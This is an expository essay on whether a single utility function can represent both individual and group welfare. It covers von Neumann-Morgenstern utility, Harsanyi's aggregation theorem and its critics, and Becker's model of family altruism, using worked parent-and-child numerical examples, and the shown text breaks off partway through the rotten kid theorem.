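# Whether one utility function can cover both individual and system-level welfare, and when separate functions are needed

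## What it would mean for one utility function to do the work of two

In decision theory, a utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists also write utility functions for groups, ranking outcomes for a household or a country, and then look for the policy that scores highest. A family of four can therefore have five functions, one for each member and one for the family.

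A separate utility function for the system sometimes adds nothing. A mother who counts her child's good among her own aims, as most parents do, already seems to include the family's good in her utility function. Defining what the utility numbers measure helps to show when a second function is needed, because much of the disagreement depends on that definition.

### What the numbers mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers in the right order can represent this ranking. But numbers that show only order are useless when outcomes depend on chance. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it looks better than a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the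 second average to 5, so the second toss now looks better.

We can solve this problem by using lotteries to set the numbers. Here, a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. We ask the traveller what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would make her indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If she says 3/4, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so Amsterdam gets 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. For this lottery, that is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok's utility, as it should be.

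John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that this works for any agent whose preferences over lotteries obey a few axioms. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses a version with four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences never run in a circle. If it prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both doesn't change that preference. And if it ranks three lotteries in order, it prefers some gamble between the best and the worst to the middle one, and prefers the middle one to some other gamble between them. Such an agent has a utility function, called its vNM utility, whose expected values put lotteries in the same order as the agent's preferences.

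The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Scoring the cities 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1 doesn't change the ranking of lotteries over them, because each new number is four times the old one plus one.

This freedom means that two travellers can have the same numbers for the three cities even if one finds that they range from terrible to wonderful and the other finds them all bad, with little difference between them. Their preferences over lotteries are identical, so we cannot use vNM utility alone to conclude that one person's gain is larger than another's.

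The numbers also don't measure happiness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk distinguish utility from well-being, and point out that utility could rise with well-being in a straight line or along a curve. When a mother's utility function gives a high number to an outcome that is good for her child but hard on her, the number reflects what she prefers, and she may be worse off if she gets it.

### A function for the whole

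The system's function is the utility function that ranks outcomes for the whole group. A hospital board uses one when it ranks treatment plans by the total health of its patients. Economists call it a social welfare function. John Harsanyi, whose theorem is central to this subject, opens *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) with Abram Bergson's original proposal that the function could be any mathematical function of economic and other social variables, chosen to suit one's ethical or political judgments, so it need not depend on individual welfare at all.

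Most welfare economists want a more restrictive function. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, describes the usual choice as a "personalist" function, which depends only on the utilities of the people in the population. Under such a function, cathedrals matter only to the extent that people care about them.

The Pareto condition is the standard way to tie such a function to the members. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the system must rank them equally. If everyone likes one option at least as much as the other, and someone likes it more, the system must rank it higher. For example, if Ann would rather go to the concert than the cinema and Bob doesn't mind, the system must rank the concert higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk read the condition as a kind of ethical individualism, since it leaves no room for what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual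 state".

The Pareto condition alone does not determine how to rank options when one person gains and another loses, such as when Ann wants the concert and Bob the cinema. These are the cases people argue about. If the members' preferences and the system's preferences also satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, then by Harsanyi's theorem the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

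### Three questions in one

Asking whether one function can cover both the individual and the whole combines three questions, about evaluation, motivation and action. An answer to one of them doesn't carry over to the others.

The evaluative question is whether one ranking of outcomes can respect every member. Such a ranking can exist even if it motivates nobody. In a town of perfect egoists, an outside planner with some way to compare the residents' utilities could add them up and rank policies by the total. The ranking would reflect every resident's utility, even though no resident would care about it.

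In terms of motivation, a single agent's own utility function can, by definition, already include the good of others. Manski insists on this against a habit among economists of assuming that people are self-centred, writing that the concept of individual utility "places no restrictions on what individuals seek to maximize". A person may want justice, or the welfare of future generations. She may also want certain groups to do badly, so an agent whose utility function includes other people isn't necessarily kind.

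Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, constructs such a function by splitting each person's vNM utility into a self-regarding part, which depends only on what happens to that person, and an other-regarding part, which depends on what happens to everyone else. The two parts add up, provided the person doesn't care how her own outcomes are correlated with other people's. This condition rules out some ordinary preferences. Suppose one coin toss leaves a mother and child both fed or both hungry, and another feeds exactly one of them. Under either toss, each of them has a 50% chance of going hungry. A mother who can't bear to eat while her child goes without will prefer the first toss, and no function that adds a term for herself to a term for her child can represent that preference.

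Agents who all hold the right utility function can still fail to bring about the best outcome. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of how computer scientists model groups of interacting agents, gives the example of two commuters. A taxi costs 20, which they split if they share it, and takes 10 units of time. The train costs each of them 5 and takes 30. The survey leaves it to each commuter to decide how to weigh cost against time, so suppose both count a unit of time as 0.6 units of cost and care only about the total burden on the pair. That burden is 32 if they share a taxi, 46 if both take the train and 49 if they split up, so both prefer the shared taxi. But if each expects the other to take the train, both will take it, because going alone by taxi would raise the total from 46 to 49.

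Manski shows another way in which people's choices can fail to reflect how they evaluate policies. Suppose people's utility has a self-centred component and an equity component, and no single person's choice noticeably affects the population. Under any given policy, each of them will then act as a self-centred person would, however much they care about equity. But if one of them became the planner, she might well give up some of her own prosperity for a fairer distribution. An economist who observed only her everyday choices would miss her concern for equity and conclude that she was self-centred.

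### A parent and a child

Even when an agent's utility function includes the good of others, how much that good counts is a further question. A second function can be redundant in two different senses.

A second function is redundant in ranking when it orders all lotteries exactly as the first does. It is then the first function with a new zero point and unit, like the second set of numbers for the three cities. Agreement about sure outcomes isn't enough. A traveller who puts Bangkok at 1/4 and one who puts it at 3/4 rank the cities in the same order, but only the first would trade Bangkok for a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

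A function is redundant in choice when it ranks the same available option highest as the other function does, even if it orders the rest differently. This is a weaker condition than agreeing on the whole ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that one can turn a ranking into a rule for choosing by taking the top option, but can't in general recover the ranking from the choices.

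Suppose a parent and child face three options. The first two columns of numbers give each person's self-regarding utility, and the third gives the system's function, which in this example is the sum of the two. The last two columns give the parent's score when she adds her child's utility to her own, weighting the child's at 0.5 and then at 0.2.

| Option | Parent | Child | System (sum) | Parent, weight 0.5 | Parent, weight 0.2 |
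|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4.5 | 2.4 |

If a parent adds her child's utility to her own with a weight of 1, her utility function is the same as the family's. A separate function for the family would be redundant for ranking outcomes.

At weight 0.5 she still picks B, so she doesn't need the system's function to make this choice. But her ranking has changed, and she now puts A well ahead of C, while the system is indifferent between them. This difference is harmless only as long as B is available. If she must instead choose between A and a coin toss between B and C, the toss is worth 9 to the system and A is worth 8, but to her the toss is worth 6 and A is worth 7. She therefore takes A when the system's function favours the toss, even though her concern for her child is the same as when she picked the family's best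 option, B.

At weight 0.2 she picks A. She is indifferent between A and B when 6 + 2*w* = 5 + 5*w*, or *w* = 1/3. Below that weight she favors herself too much, choosing A to gain one unit of her own utility while the child loses three. Above a weight of 2 she favors the child too much, choosing C and giving up four units of her own utility for two of the child's. Between 1/3 and 2, her function and the system's both rank B first. Their full rankings match only when *w* is exactly 1, because A and C tie for the system and tie for her only at that weight.

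The parent at weight 0.2 does love her child. She would give up a unit of her own utility for any gain to the child of more than five. If the child also puts a weight of 0.2 on the parent's utility, the child's scores for A, B and C are 3.2, 6 and 7.2. So the parent wants A and the child wants C, while the sum is highest for B. Each cares about the other's good, but neither weighs it as the system does. Mori allows more generally that everyone in a society may put some positive weight on everyone else's good and still differ in the weights.

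All of this assumed that one unit of the parent's utility is worth one unit of the child's. As with the two travellers, their preferences alone can't establish that. Adding 100 to each of the child's numbers doesn't change the ranking, because every sum goes up by 100. But multiplying the child's numbers by three makes the sums 12, 20 and 22, so C comes out best even though the child's preferences haven't changed. The encyclopedia's entry on social choice calls the missing assumption unit comparability, which allows us to rescale everyone's utility by the same factor and shift each person's zero separately, but not to rescale one person's utility alone. Anyone who says that a parent gives her child "the right weight" is already assuming some comparison between their units.

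Four positions on when one function is enough recur in the literature. The first is that the whole has a single ranking, built from its members' utilities, which anyone can use to judge outcomes. The second is that each agent has one function that includes the good of others, as in the economist Gary Becker's account of altruism in the family. The third is that a single person has two rankings, one for her own ends and one for what she judges best from an impartial standpoint, and that neither can replace the other. The fourth comes from people who design systems of many agents. They may set one goal for the system and a separate goal for each part, hoping that the parts will achieve the system's goal by pursuing their own.

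## One ranking for the whole, built from its members' utilities

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the strongest argument that one function is enough for judging outcomes. It builds a single utility function for the group from the members' own preferences. It doesn't require members to care about each other, or a theory of what makes a life go well.

### The premises and the conclusion

The premises are the ones already mentioned: the members' preferences and the system's all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the Pareto condition ties the system to the members. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Call the members' vNM utility functions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, and the system's *W*. It follows that there are numbers *a*₁, ..., *a*ₙ and *b* such that

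*W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + ... + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ + *b*.

The *a*'s are the members' weights, and *b* only moves the zero point.

A hospital board might want to rank treatment plans by the utility of the worst-off patient, or by the product of the patients' utilities. Except by coincidence, neither rule has the required form, so a board that uses one of them must break one of the premises.

The members and the system must also agree about the probabilities. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) lists several papers showing that the result fails when members hold different beliefs.

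### Why the function has to be a sum

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk have a neat way of showing where the addition comes from. Ann's favourite fruit is the apple and Bob's is the strawberry, and neither likes coconuts. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their favourite or both get a coconut. In another, the toss decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. Either way, each has a 50% chance of their favourite. If each cares only about their own fruit, both are indifferent between the lotteries, so the system must be as well:

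½*W*(both) + ½*W*(neither) = ½*W*(only Ann) + ½*W*(only Bob).

If we set the zero point so that *W*(neither) = 0, the equation becomes *W*(both) = *W*(only Ann) + *W*(only Bob), so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone.

This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. A proof by linear algebra doesn't need this assumption.

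The parent and child from the earlier example show how that proof works. The parent's utilities for A, B and C were 6, 5 and 1, and the child's were 2, 5 and 7. If a new outcome D gives each of them 4, and the family ranks outcomes by the utility of whoever does worse, then A scores 2, C scores 1 and D scores 4. A lottery that yields A with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5 gives the parent an expected utility of 3/5 × 6 + 2/5 × 1 = 4 and the child 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 7 = 4, so both are indifferent between the lottery and D. But the family's function gives the lottery only 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so the family prefers D, which violates the Pareto condition. Anyone who thinks the family should prefer D because equality matters in itself has to give up one of Harsanyi's premises.

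The general proof shows that such a pair of lotteries exists for any *W* that isn't a weighted sum. Each utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one for each outcome.

1. Suppose *W* is not a combination of *u*₁, ..., *u*ₙ and a constant. By a standard fact of linear algebra, there is then a list *d*, with one number *d*(*x*) for each outcome *x*, that has three properties. Its entries sum to zero. For every member *i*, the sum of *d*(*x*)*u*ᵢ(*x*) over all outcomes is zero. And the sum of *d*(*x*)*W*(*x*) is not zero.
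2. Let *p* be the lottery that gives each of the *m* outcomes the probability 1/*m*. Let *q* give outcome *x* the probability 1/*m* + *εd*(*x*), where *ε* is a positive number small enough to keep every probability above zero. Because the entries of *d* sum to zero, the probabilities in *q* still add up to 1.
3. Member *i*'s expected utility under *q* differs from that under *p* by *ε* times the sum of *d*(*x*)*u*ᵢ(*x*), which is zero. So every member is indifferent between *p* and *q*.
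4. The system's expected utility differs by *ε* times the sum of *d*(*x*)*W*(*x*), which isn't zero. So the system is not indifferent, and this contradicts the Pareto condition.

In the family's case, *d* takes a probability of 1 away from D and adds 3/5 to A and 2/5 to C.

### Finding the weights

Suppose only A, B and C are available, and the family is indifferent between B and C and prefers both to A. This is enough to determine all of its preferences over lotteries, because we can set *W*(A) = 0 and *W*(B) = *W*(C) = 1. Writing *a*₁ for the parent's weight and *a*₂ for the child's, we get three equations:

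- A: 6*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ + *b* = 0
- B: 5*a*₁ + 5*a*₂ + *b* = 1
- C: *a*₁ + 7*a*₂ + *b* = 1

Subtracting the equation for C from the one for B gives 4*a*₁ = 2*a*₂, so the child's weight is twice the parent's. Subtracting the equation for A from the one for B gives 3*a*₂ − *a*₁ = 1. The solution is *a*₁ = 0.2, *a*₂ = 0.4 and *b* = −2. The family's ranking therefore implies that one unit of the child's utility counts as much as two of the parent's, even if the family never discussed that trade-off.

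The proof above used only the indifference half of the Pareto condition, and that half allows negative weights. If a family likes A and C equally and B least, so that *W* is 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, solving the equations again gives each person a weight of −0.5. This family prefers a coin toss between A and C to B for certain. But the parent prefers B (5 against an expected 3.5), and so does the child (5 against 4.5). The other half of the condition excludes this family, because it requires the system to prefer an option when someone strictly prefers it and nobody objects.

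According to Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the signs of the weights depend on the version of the condition. If the system must only be indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the weights can have any sign. If it must also like one option at least as much as another whenever every member does, we can choose weights that are all zero or more. If one member's strict preference must also decide the ranking when all the others are indifferent, we can choose weights that are all positive.

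The weights are unique when, for each member, there are two options that differ in utility for that member but not for the others. For example, the parent is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 4/5 chance of A and a 1/5 chance of C, since both are worth 5 to her. To the child, B is worth 5 and the lottery 3. The family in the first example values B at 1 and the lottery at 0.2. Only the child's utility differs between the two options, so the child's weight must be 0.8/2 = 0.4.

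We can't isolate a member's weight in this way if her utility is a combination of the others'. Suppose a grandmother's utility is the parent's plus the child's, *u*₃ = *u*₁ + *u*₂, and the family's function is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃. The same function can be written as 2*u*₁ + 2*u*₂, which gives the grandmother zero weight, or as 3*u*₁ + 3*u*₂ − *u*₃, which gives her a negative weight. We can't determine from the family's ranking which weights are right. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) use a similar case in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* to show that negative weights can appear even under the full Pareto condition. They also state that the weights are unique exactly when no member's function is a combination of the others' plus a constant. People who care about each other can easily fail this requirement.

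### What the weights leave open

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that weights exist, but any positive weights satisfy its premises. A family that gives the child's utility a thousand times the weight of the parent's satisfies the premises as well as one that weights the two equally.

Even a unique set of weights is hard to interpret. If we triple the child's utility numbers and divide the child's weight by three, the family's ranking stays the same. So when the child's weight is twice the parent's, the family may be favouring the child, or the weight may only be correcting for the units we chose for the child's utility. To tell which, we would need a comparison between the child's units and the parent's, which we can't get from preferences alone.

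The economist Amartya Sen also objected that Harsanyi took one set of preferences as given, so nothing in the theorem prevents the weights from changing whenever the preferences do. If Bob stopped liking strawberries, for example, the system could double the weight it gives to Ann's utility.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, closes this gap by treating the system as a rule that takes any list of von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility functions, one for each member, and returns a ranking of the lotteries that satisfies the vNM axioms. Mongin keeps the Pareto condition and adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities for those two. With at least three outcomes, the same weights must then apply to every list of utility functions.

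The proof first shows that the rule's ranking depends only on the members' utility numbers. Suppose two lotteries give Ann and Bob the utilities (3, 1) and (2, 2). If their tastes change and two different lotteries now give them the same pairs of numbers, the rule must rank the second two as it ranked the first two. The rule therefore ranks lists of numbers, and because that ranking inherits the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a weighted sum with fixed weights represents it. Mongin can then require anonymity, which Harsanyi's original setting cannot express. Anonymity means that swapping the members' utility functions doesn't change the ranking, and it makes the weights equal.

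Fixed weights don't adjust when we triple the child's numbers, so tripling them can change the ranking, and the numbers must already be comparable between people. To avoid such comparisons, we could require that the ranking stay the same when we rescale any one person's utility. Mongin shows that this requirement, together with independence of irrelevant alternatives and the full Pareto condition, leaves only dictatorship, in which the system always follows a single member's strict preferences, whatever the others want.

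Critics have therefore suspected Harsanyi of assuming the comparisons he seemed to derive. The philosopher John Broome traces these comparisons to the premise that the system can rank every pair of lotteries, since in some pairs, choosing one lottery over the other makes Ann better off and Bob worse off. Mongin thinks the comparisons enter elsewhere too, but accepts Broome's main point that the argument isn't circular. Harsanyi assumes that the system has some way of trading one person's gain against another's loss, and derives that the rate must be constant. This is a substantial result about the form of the ranking, but it doesn't help a group that can't agree on the rate.

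### Whether the total measures welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, a new foundation. Sen accepted the mathematics but rejected this interpretation. The numbers in the theorem come from choices between lotteries, and Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" to add up.

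Suppose everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which Ann and Bob both have a well-being of 5 with one in which Ann has 10 and Bob has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second, so a system that adds up utilities ranks the equal outcome higher. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk identify this as prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. They conclude more generally that, if it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, Harsanyi's premises tie the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. A system that is neutral about how well-being is distributed must therefore rank an even chance of Ann doubling her well-being or losing it all as just as good as her keeping what she has.

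The economist John Weymark raised a related objection, that whether a system's utility is the sum of its members' utilities depends on how we represent preferences as numbers. If we replace each member's expected utility *U* with *e* to the power of *U*, and do the same for the system, every preference over lotteries stays the same, but the system's utility becomes the product of its members' utilities instead of their sum.

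Harsanyi never really answered this. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes his reply that Sen would have us rank policies as utilitarians do but describe the ranking in other words, an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

Fleurbaey and Mongin give a better answer. They start with a utilitarian of the old kind, who has her own measure of well-being and ranks sure outcomes by the total, and then have her rank lotteries too, under Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose again that Ann's and Bob's vNM utilities are the square roots of their well-being. One option gives each of them a well-being of 4. The other is a coin toss that gives one of them 16 and the other 0. Ann's utility from the first option is √4 = 2, and her expected utility from the toss is ½ × √16 + ½ × 0 = 2. The same goes for Bob. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto condition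 the utilitarian must be indifferent too. But total well-being is 8 under the first option and 16 however the coin lands, so by the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms she must prefer the toss. She therefore can't satisfy both the Pareto condition and the axioms while ranking sure outcomes by total well-being.

Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that she escapes such contradictions only if well-being and vNM utility differ at most in their zero points and units. (They assume that people's well-being can vary independently, as it can when everyone has private goods to consume or throw away.) Any other system that meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. They concede that the weights still need not be equal.

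A utilitarian who accepts the conditions for lotteries has to measure well-being in von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) units. But the utilitarian in the example could reject one of the conditions. She might say that Ann and Bob are too cautious for their own good, and that she prefers the toss because it doubles the total, even though neither of them prefers it. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that people have challenged both the Pareto condition under risk and, following the economist Peter Diamond, the vNM axioms for the system. A critic who is confident of an independent measure of well-being has a reason to challenge one of these too.

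Greaves doubts that there was any such measure. A cubic box that is "twice as big" as another could have twice the side length, twice the area on each face or twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which box is bigger, but not which of these "twice as big" means. She suggests that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before the 1940s, was vague in the same way. They could say which of two lives was better for someone, but had no definite meaning for one improvement being twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi made the word precise in one permissible way, and a weighted form of utilitarianism is true under that meaning. She holds the historical claim only tentatively.

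There are other ways to make "well-being" precise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention a method from health economics in which people judge how many years in some state of health are as good as one year in a good state. Someone could value ten years exactly twice as much as five by this method and still prefer five years for certain to an even chance of ten years or none. Her vNM utility would then be nonlinear in years of life, while this measure of her well-being would be linear. Greaves can reply that we'd expect several reasonable measures if the word is vague. But then choosing the vNM measure is a decision, and someone who ranks policies by another measure isn't making a mistake about what well-being is.

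So Sen's objection still counts against the claim that Harsanyi proved utilitarianism, but much less against the claim that one function can rank outcomes for everyone. If the premises hold, *W* ranks the lotteries and respects the members' preferences, whatever the utility numbers measure.

### When members can't rank everything

Harsanyi assumed that every member can compare any two lotteries. Real people often can't, and Danan and colleagues add that an observer may know only part of a person's preferences even when those preferences are complete.

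We can describe an undecided person with a set of utility functions instead of one. She likes one option at least as much as another only if every function in her set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher, she reserves judgment.

Suppose Ann and Bob can go to a concert, go to the cinema or stay at home. Ann has one utility function. Bob knows he'd rather go out but can't decide between the concert and the cinema, so he has two functions and every mixture of them. The last two columns show the sum of Ann's utility and each of Bob's two functions.

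| Option | Ann | Bob, first function | Bob, second function | Ann + Bob's first | Ann + Bob's second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cinema | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Concert | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

One version of the Pareto condition requires the system to rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does. Danan and colleagues show that, subject to a technical condition, the system meets this requirement exactly when each function in its set is a weighted sum of one function from each member, with no negative weights. So the pair could adopt both sums in the table and reserve judgment between the concert and the cinema. It could also adopt only one of them. If it adopts the sum with Bob's second function, it has a single utility function again and ranks the cinema first.

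That is an odd choice for the pair, because Ann prefers the concert and Bob hasn't made up his mind, so neither thinks the cinema is at least as good as the concert. The Pareto condition doesn't apply, because Bob doesn't think the concert is at least as good as the cinema either. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a second condition: if no member ranks one option at least as high as another, the system mustn't either. They prove that, provided there are two outcomes that all the members' functions rank the same way, this condition holds exactly when, whichever function we pick for each member, the system's set contains some weighted sum of those picks.

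For Ann and Bob, this nearly always requires more than one function. Measured from staying at home, any sum that gives Bob's first function a positive weight makes the concert more than twice as good as the cinema, while any sum that gives his second function a positive weight makes it less than twice as good, so no single function can match both. One function can satisfy the condition only if it gives Bob no weight and adopts Ann's utilities. If Bob's preferences are to count whichever of his functions we pick, the system's ranking has to leave undecided some of the comparisons that he leaves undecided.

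Kurata and Nakamura's condition also matters when all the members are undecided in the same way. If they all have the same set of utility functions, the Pareto condition alone lets the system discard some of those functions and become more decisive than any member. Together, the two conditions require the system to keep the whole set, though the functions' zero points and units may change.

A system can need a set of functions even when its members are sure of their preferences, because it may be unsure how much weight to give each member. Suppose the parent's weight is 1 and the family can't decide where the child's weight should fall between 1/3 and 2. B was best throughout that range, so the family can choose B without deciding. If B becomes unavailable, the family will have to decide whether the child's weight is below 1, where A is better than C, or above 1, where C is better.

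## One function per agent, with the good of others inside it

A family that can't agree on weights may not need a separate family function. The economist Gary Becker thought one member's utility function could serve as the family's, provided that member cared enough about the others to give them money.

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) complained that economists had lost sight of motives such as benevolence as their theory of consumer demand became more rigorous. In Becker's theory, a husband's utility can rise with his wife's consumption as well as his own.

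Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a "consensus" links family members' preferences, in the form of a welfare function that takes into account how deserving each member is. Becker asked why we shouldn't simply put those judgments into some member's own preferences.

### The head of the family

Becker's "head" is a family member who gives money to all the others because she cares about their welfare. Suppose a parent has an income of 100 and her child has 20. The child cares only about his own consumption. The parent's utility is the logarithm of her consumption plus the logarithm of his, which is highest when they consume equal amounts. So she gives him 40, and each consumes 60.

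If the government takes 10 from the parent and gives it to the child, their incomes become 90 and 30. She then gives him 30 instead of 40, and each still consumes 60. If the child instead loses half his income, the family has 110 and each consumes 55, so the parent absorbs half of his loss. In both cases, the parent's utility function and the family's total income are enough to predict what each of them consumes. Becker says that in this sense the family's utility function is identical to that of its head, who is the parent here.

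This doesn't depend on the head having power over the others. A parent who could dictate everyone's consumption would still choose 60 each. An altruistic husband also wouldn't need a rule against reading in bed, because he would read only if he valued it more than the sleep his wife lost.

But the family's function is then only as fair as the head is. If the parent gave the child's logarithm a weight of 0.5, she would keep 80 and leave him with 40, and that would count as the family's preferred division. In Harsanyi's terms, Becker's family function puts all the weight on the parent's utility, so the child's good counts only to the extent that it raises hers. Some families also have no head, which Becker notes can happen when everyone is too selfish to give or when everyone is so altruistic that nobody will accept a gift.

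This parent also cares about her child's welfare as he sees it, but many parents care about particular things their children consume, such as education, which Becker calls "merit goods". Suppose a student would spend 40 cents of any extra dollar on education. If his parent gives him a dollar for tuition, he can cut his own spending on education by 60 cents and use that money elsewhere. Education spending rises by only 40 cents, so each extra dollar of education costs her $2.50. Once he spends none of his own money on education, any further tuition money all goes to education, but he would rather have the cash. Moving income from her to him would then change what they consume, because he wouldn't spend it as she would.

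### When concern runs both ways

Now suppose the child cares about the parent too. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the parent's and child's self-regarding utilities. Each person's full utility, *U*₁ or *U*₂, also includes the other's full utility, multiplied by a weight *α*:

*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *αU*₂

*U*₂ = *u*₂ + *αU*₁

This looks circular, since each person's utility depends on the other's. But substituting the second equation into the first gives *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *αu*₂ + *α*²*U*₁, and therefore

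*U*₁ = (*u*₁ + *αu*₂)/(1 − *α*²).

The child's formula is the same with *u*₁ and *u*₂ swapped. The earlier options A, B and C gave the parent self-regarding utilities of 6, 5 and 1 and the child 2, 5 and 7. Their full utilities are:

| Option | Parent, *α* = 0.5 | Child, *α* = 0.5 | Parent, *α* = 0.9 | Child, *α* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.3 | 6.7 | 41.1 | 38.9 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
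| C | 6 | 10 | 38.4 | 41.6 |

At *α* = 0.5, the parent prefers A to C and the child prefers C to A. Dividing by 1 − *α*² makes all the numbers larger but doesn't change anyone's ranking. So the parent ranks the options as if she put a weight of 0.5 on the child's self-regarding utility alone. Also being happy that the child is happy for her doesn't bring her ranking any closer to his.

As *α* rises towards 1, both rankings approach the ranking by *u*₁ + *u*₂, though they still disagree about A and C at every value below 1. When the choice was between A and a coin toss between B and C, the sum of the self-regarding utilities favoured the toss, but a parent with a weight of 0.5 chose A. She switches to the toss once *α* exceeds 0.75, and the child prefers the toss throughout.

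The utility of B is 5/(1 − *α*), which grows without limit as *α* approaches 1. It is 10 at *α* = 0.5, 50 at 0.9 and 500 at 0.99. At *α* = 1, the two equations can both hold only if *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 0. For B that sum is 10, so B has no finite utility for either person.

When *α* is above 1, a solution exists but makes no sense. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, discuss an example from the economist David Pearce in which *α* = 2. The formula becomes *U*₁ = −(*u*₁ + 2*u*₂)/3, so the parent and child are both better off when either of them has less, even though they are supposed to love each other. If we follow the effects one at a time, a loss of 1 to the parent lowers the child's utility by 2, which lowers the parent's by another 4, and so on without end.

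Two people can still care about each other equally. A parent and child can both rank outcomes by *u*₁ + *u*₂, but they can't get that ranking by each adding the other's *full* utility at a weight of 1.

For a larger group, we can collect the weights in a matrix *A*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*'s full utility, and the diagonal is zero. Then *U* = *u* + *AU*, which gives

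*U* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*u*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. We can also write this as *u* + *Au* + *A*²*u* + ..., which starts with people's self-regarding utilities, then adds their concern for each other, then their concern for that concern. When no weight is negative, the formula makes sense only if this series has a finite sum. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies such systems using matrices with a dominant diagonal. For *I* − *A*, this means that we can choose units for people's utilities so that each person's weights on all the others add up to less than 1. With two people, it means that the product of their weights must be below 1, a condition Becker had given in a footnote. A mother can put a weight of 2 on her child's utility, provided that the child's weight on hers is below 1/2.

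In a group of three, mutual concern does change the rankings. Suppose everyone puts a weight of 0.4 on each of the other two. When something good happens to Bob, Ann is happier both for Bob and because Carol is happy for him. Solving the equations shows that Ann ranks outcomes as if she put a weight of 2/3 on Bob's self-regarding utility. At weights just below 1/2, all three rankings are almost the same as the ranking by the sum.

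Ray and Vohra prove that when people's utilities depend on each other in this way, any outcome where nobody can gain by changing only their own action is Pareto optimal, under certain assumptions. Pareto optimal means that any change that makes someone better off makes someone else worse off. The result holds even if the people hate each other. It assumes that each person's action affects the others only through that person's full utility, that utilities respond continuously to each other, and that any set of actions gives everyone a single, finite utility, even if we hold some people's utilities fixed.

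But the first assumption is very restrictive. A gift of money raises the child's consumption directly, whatever it does to the parent's utility, so Becker's family doesn't fit. Neither does the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both would be better off if neither did. Ray and Vohra show that we can make the dilemma fit only by dropping one of the other assumptions. They don't claim that situations covered by their theorem are common.

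### The Rotten Kid theorem

Becker argued that a family needs much less love than this. If the head cares enough to give money to everyone, even a selfish child will act in the family's interest. He called this the "rotten kid" theorem.

In the earlier example, the parent has 100 and the selfish child has 20. Suppose the child can earn 10 by using her car for a delivery job, which would do 15 worth of damage to it.

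1. If he takes the job, their incomes become 85 and 30, and the family has 115 instead of 120.
2. The parent still wants them to consume equal amounts, so she gives him 27.5 and each consumes 57.5.
3. The child foresees this. He would consume 60 if he turned the job down, so he turns it down.

By the same reasoning, he would give up 10 of his own income to raise his parent's by 15. The family would then have 125, and each would consume 62.5.

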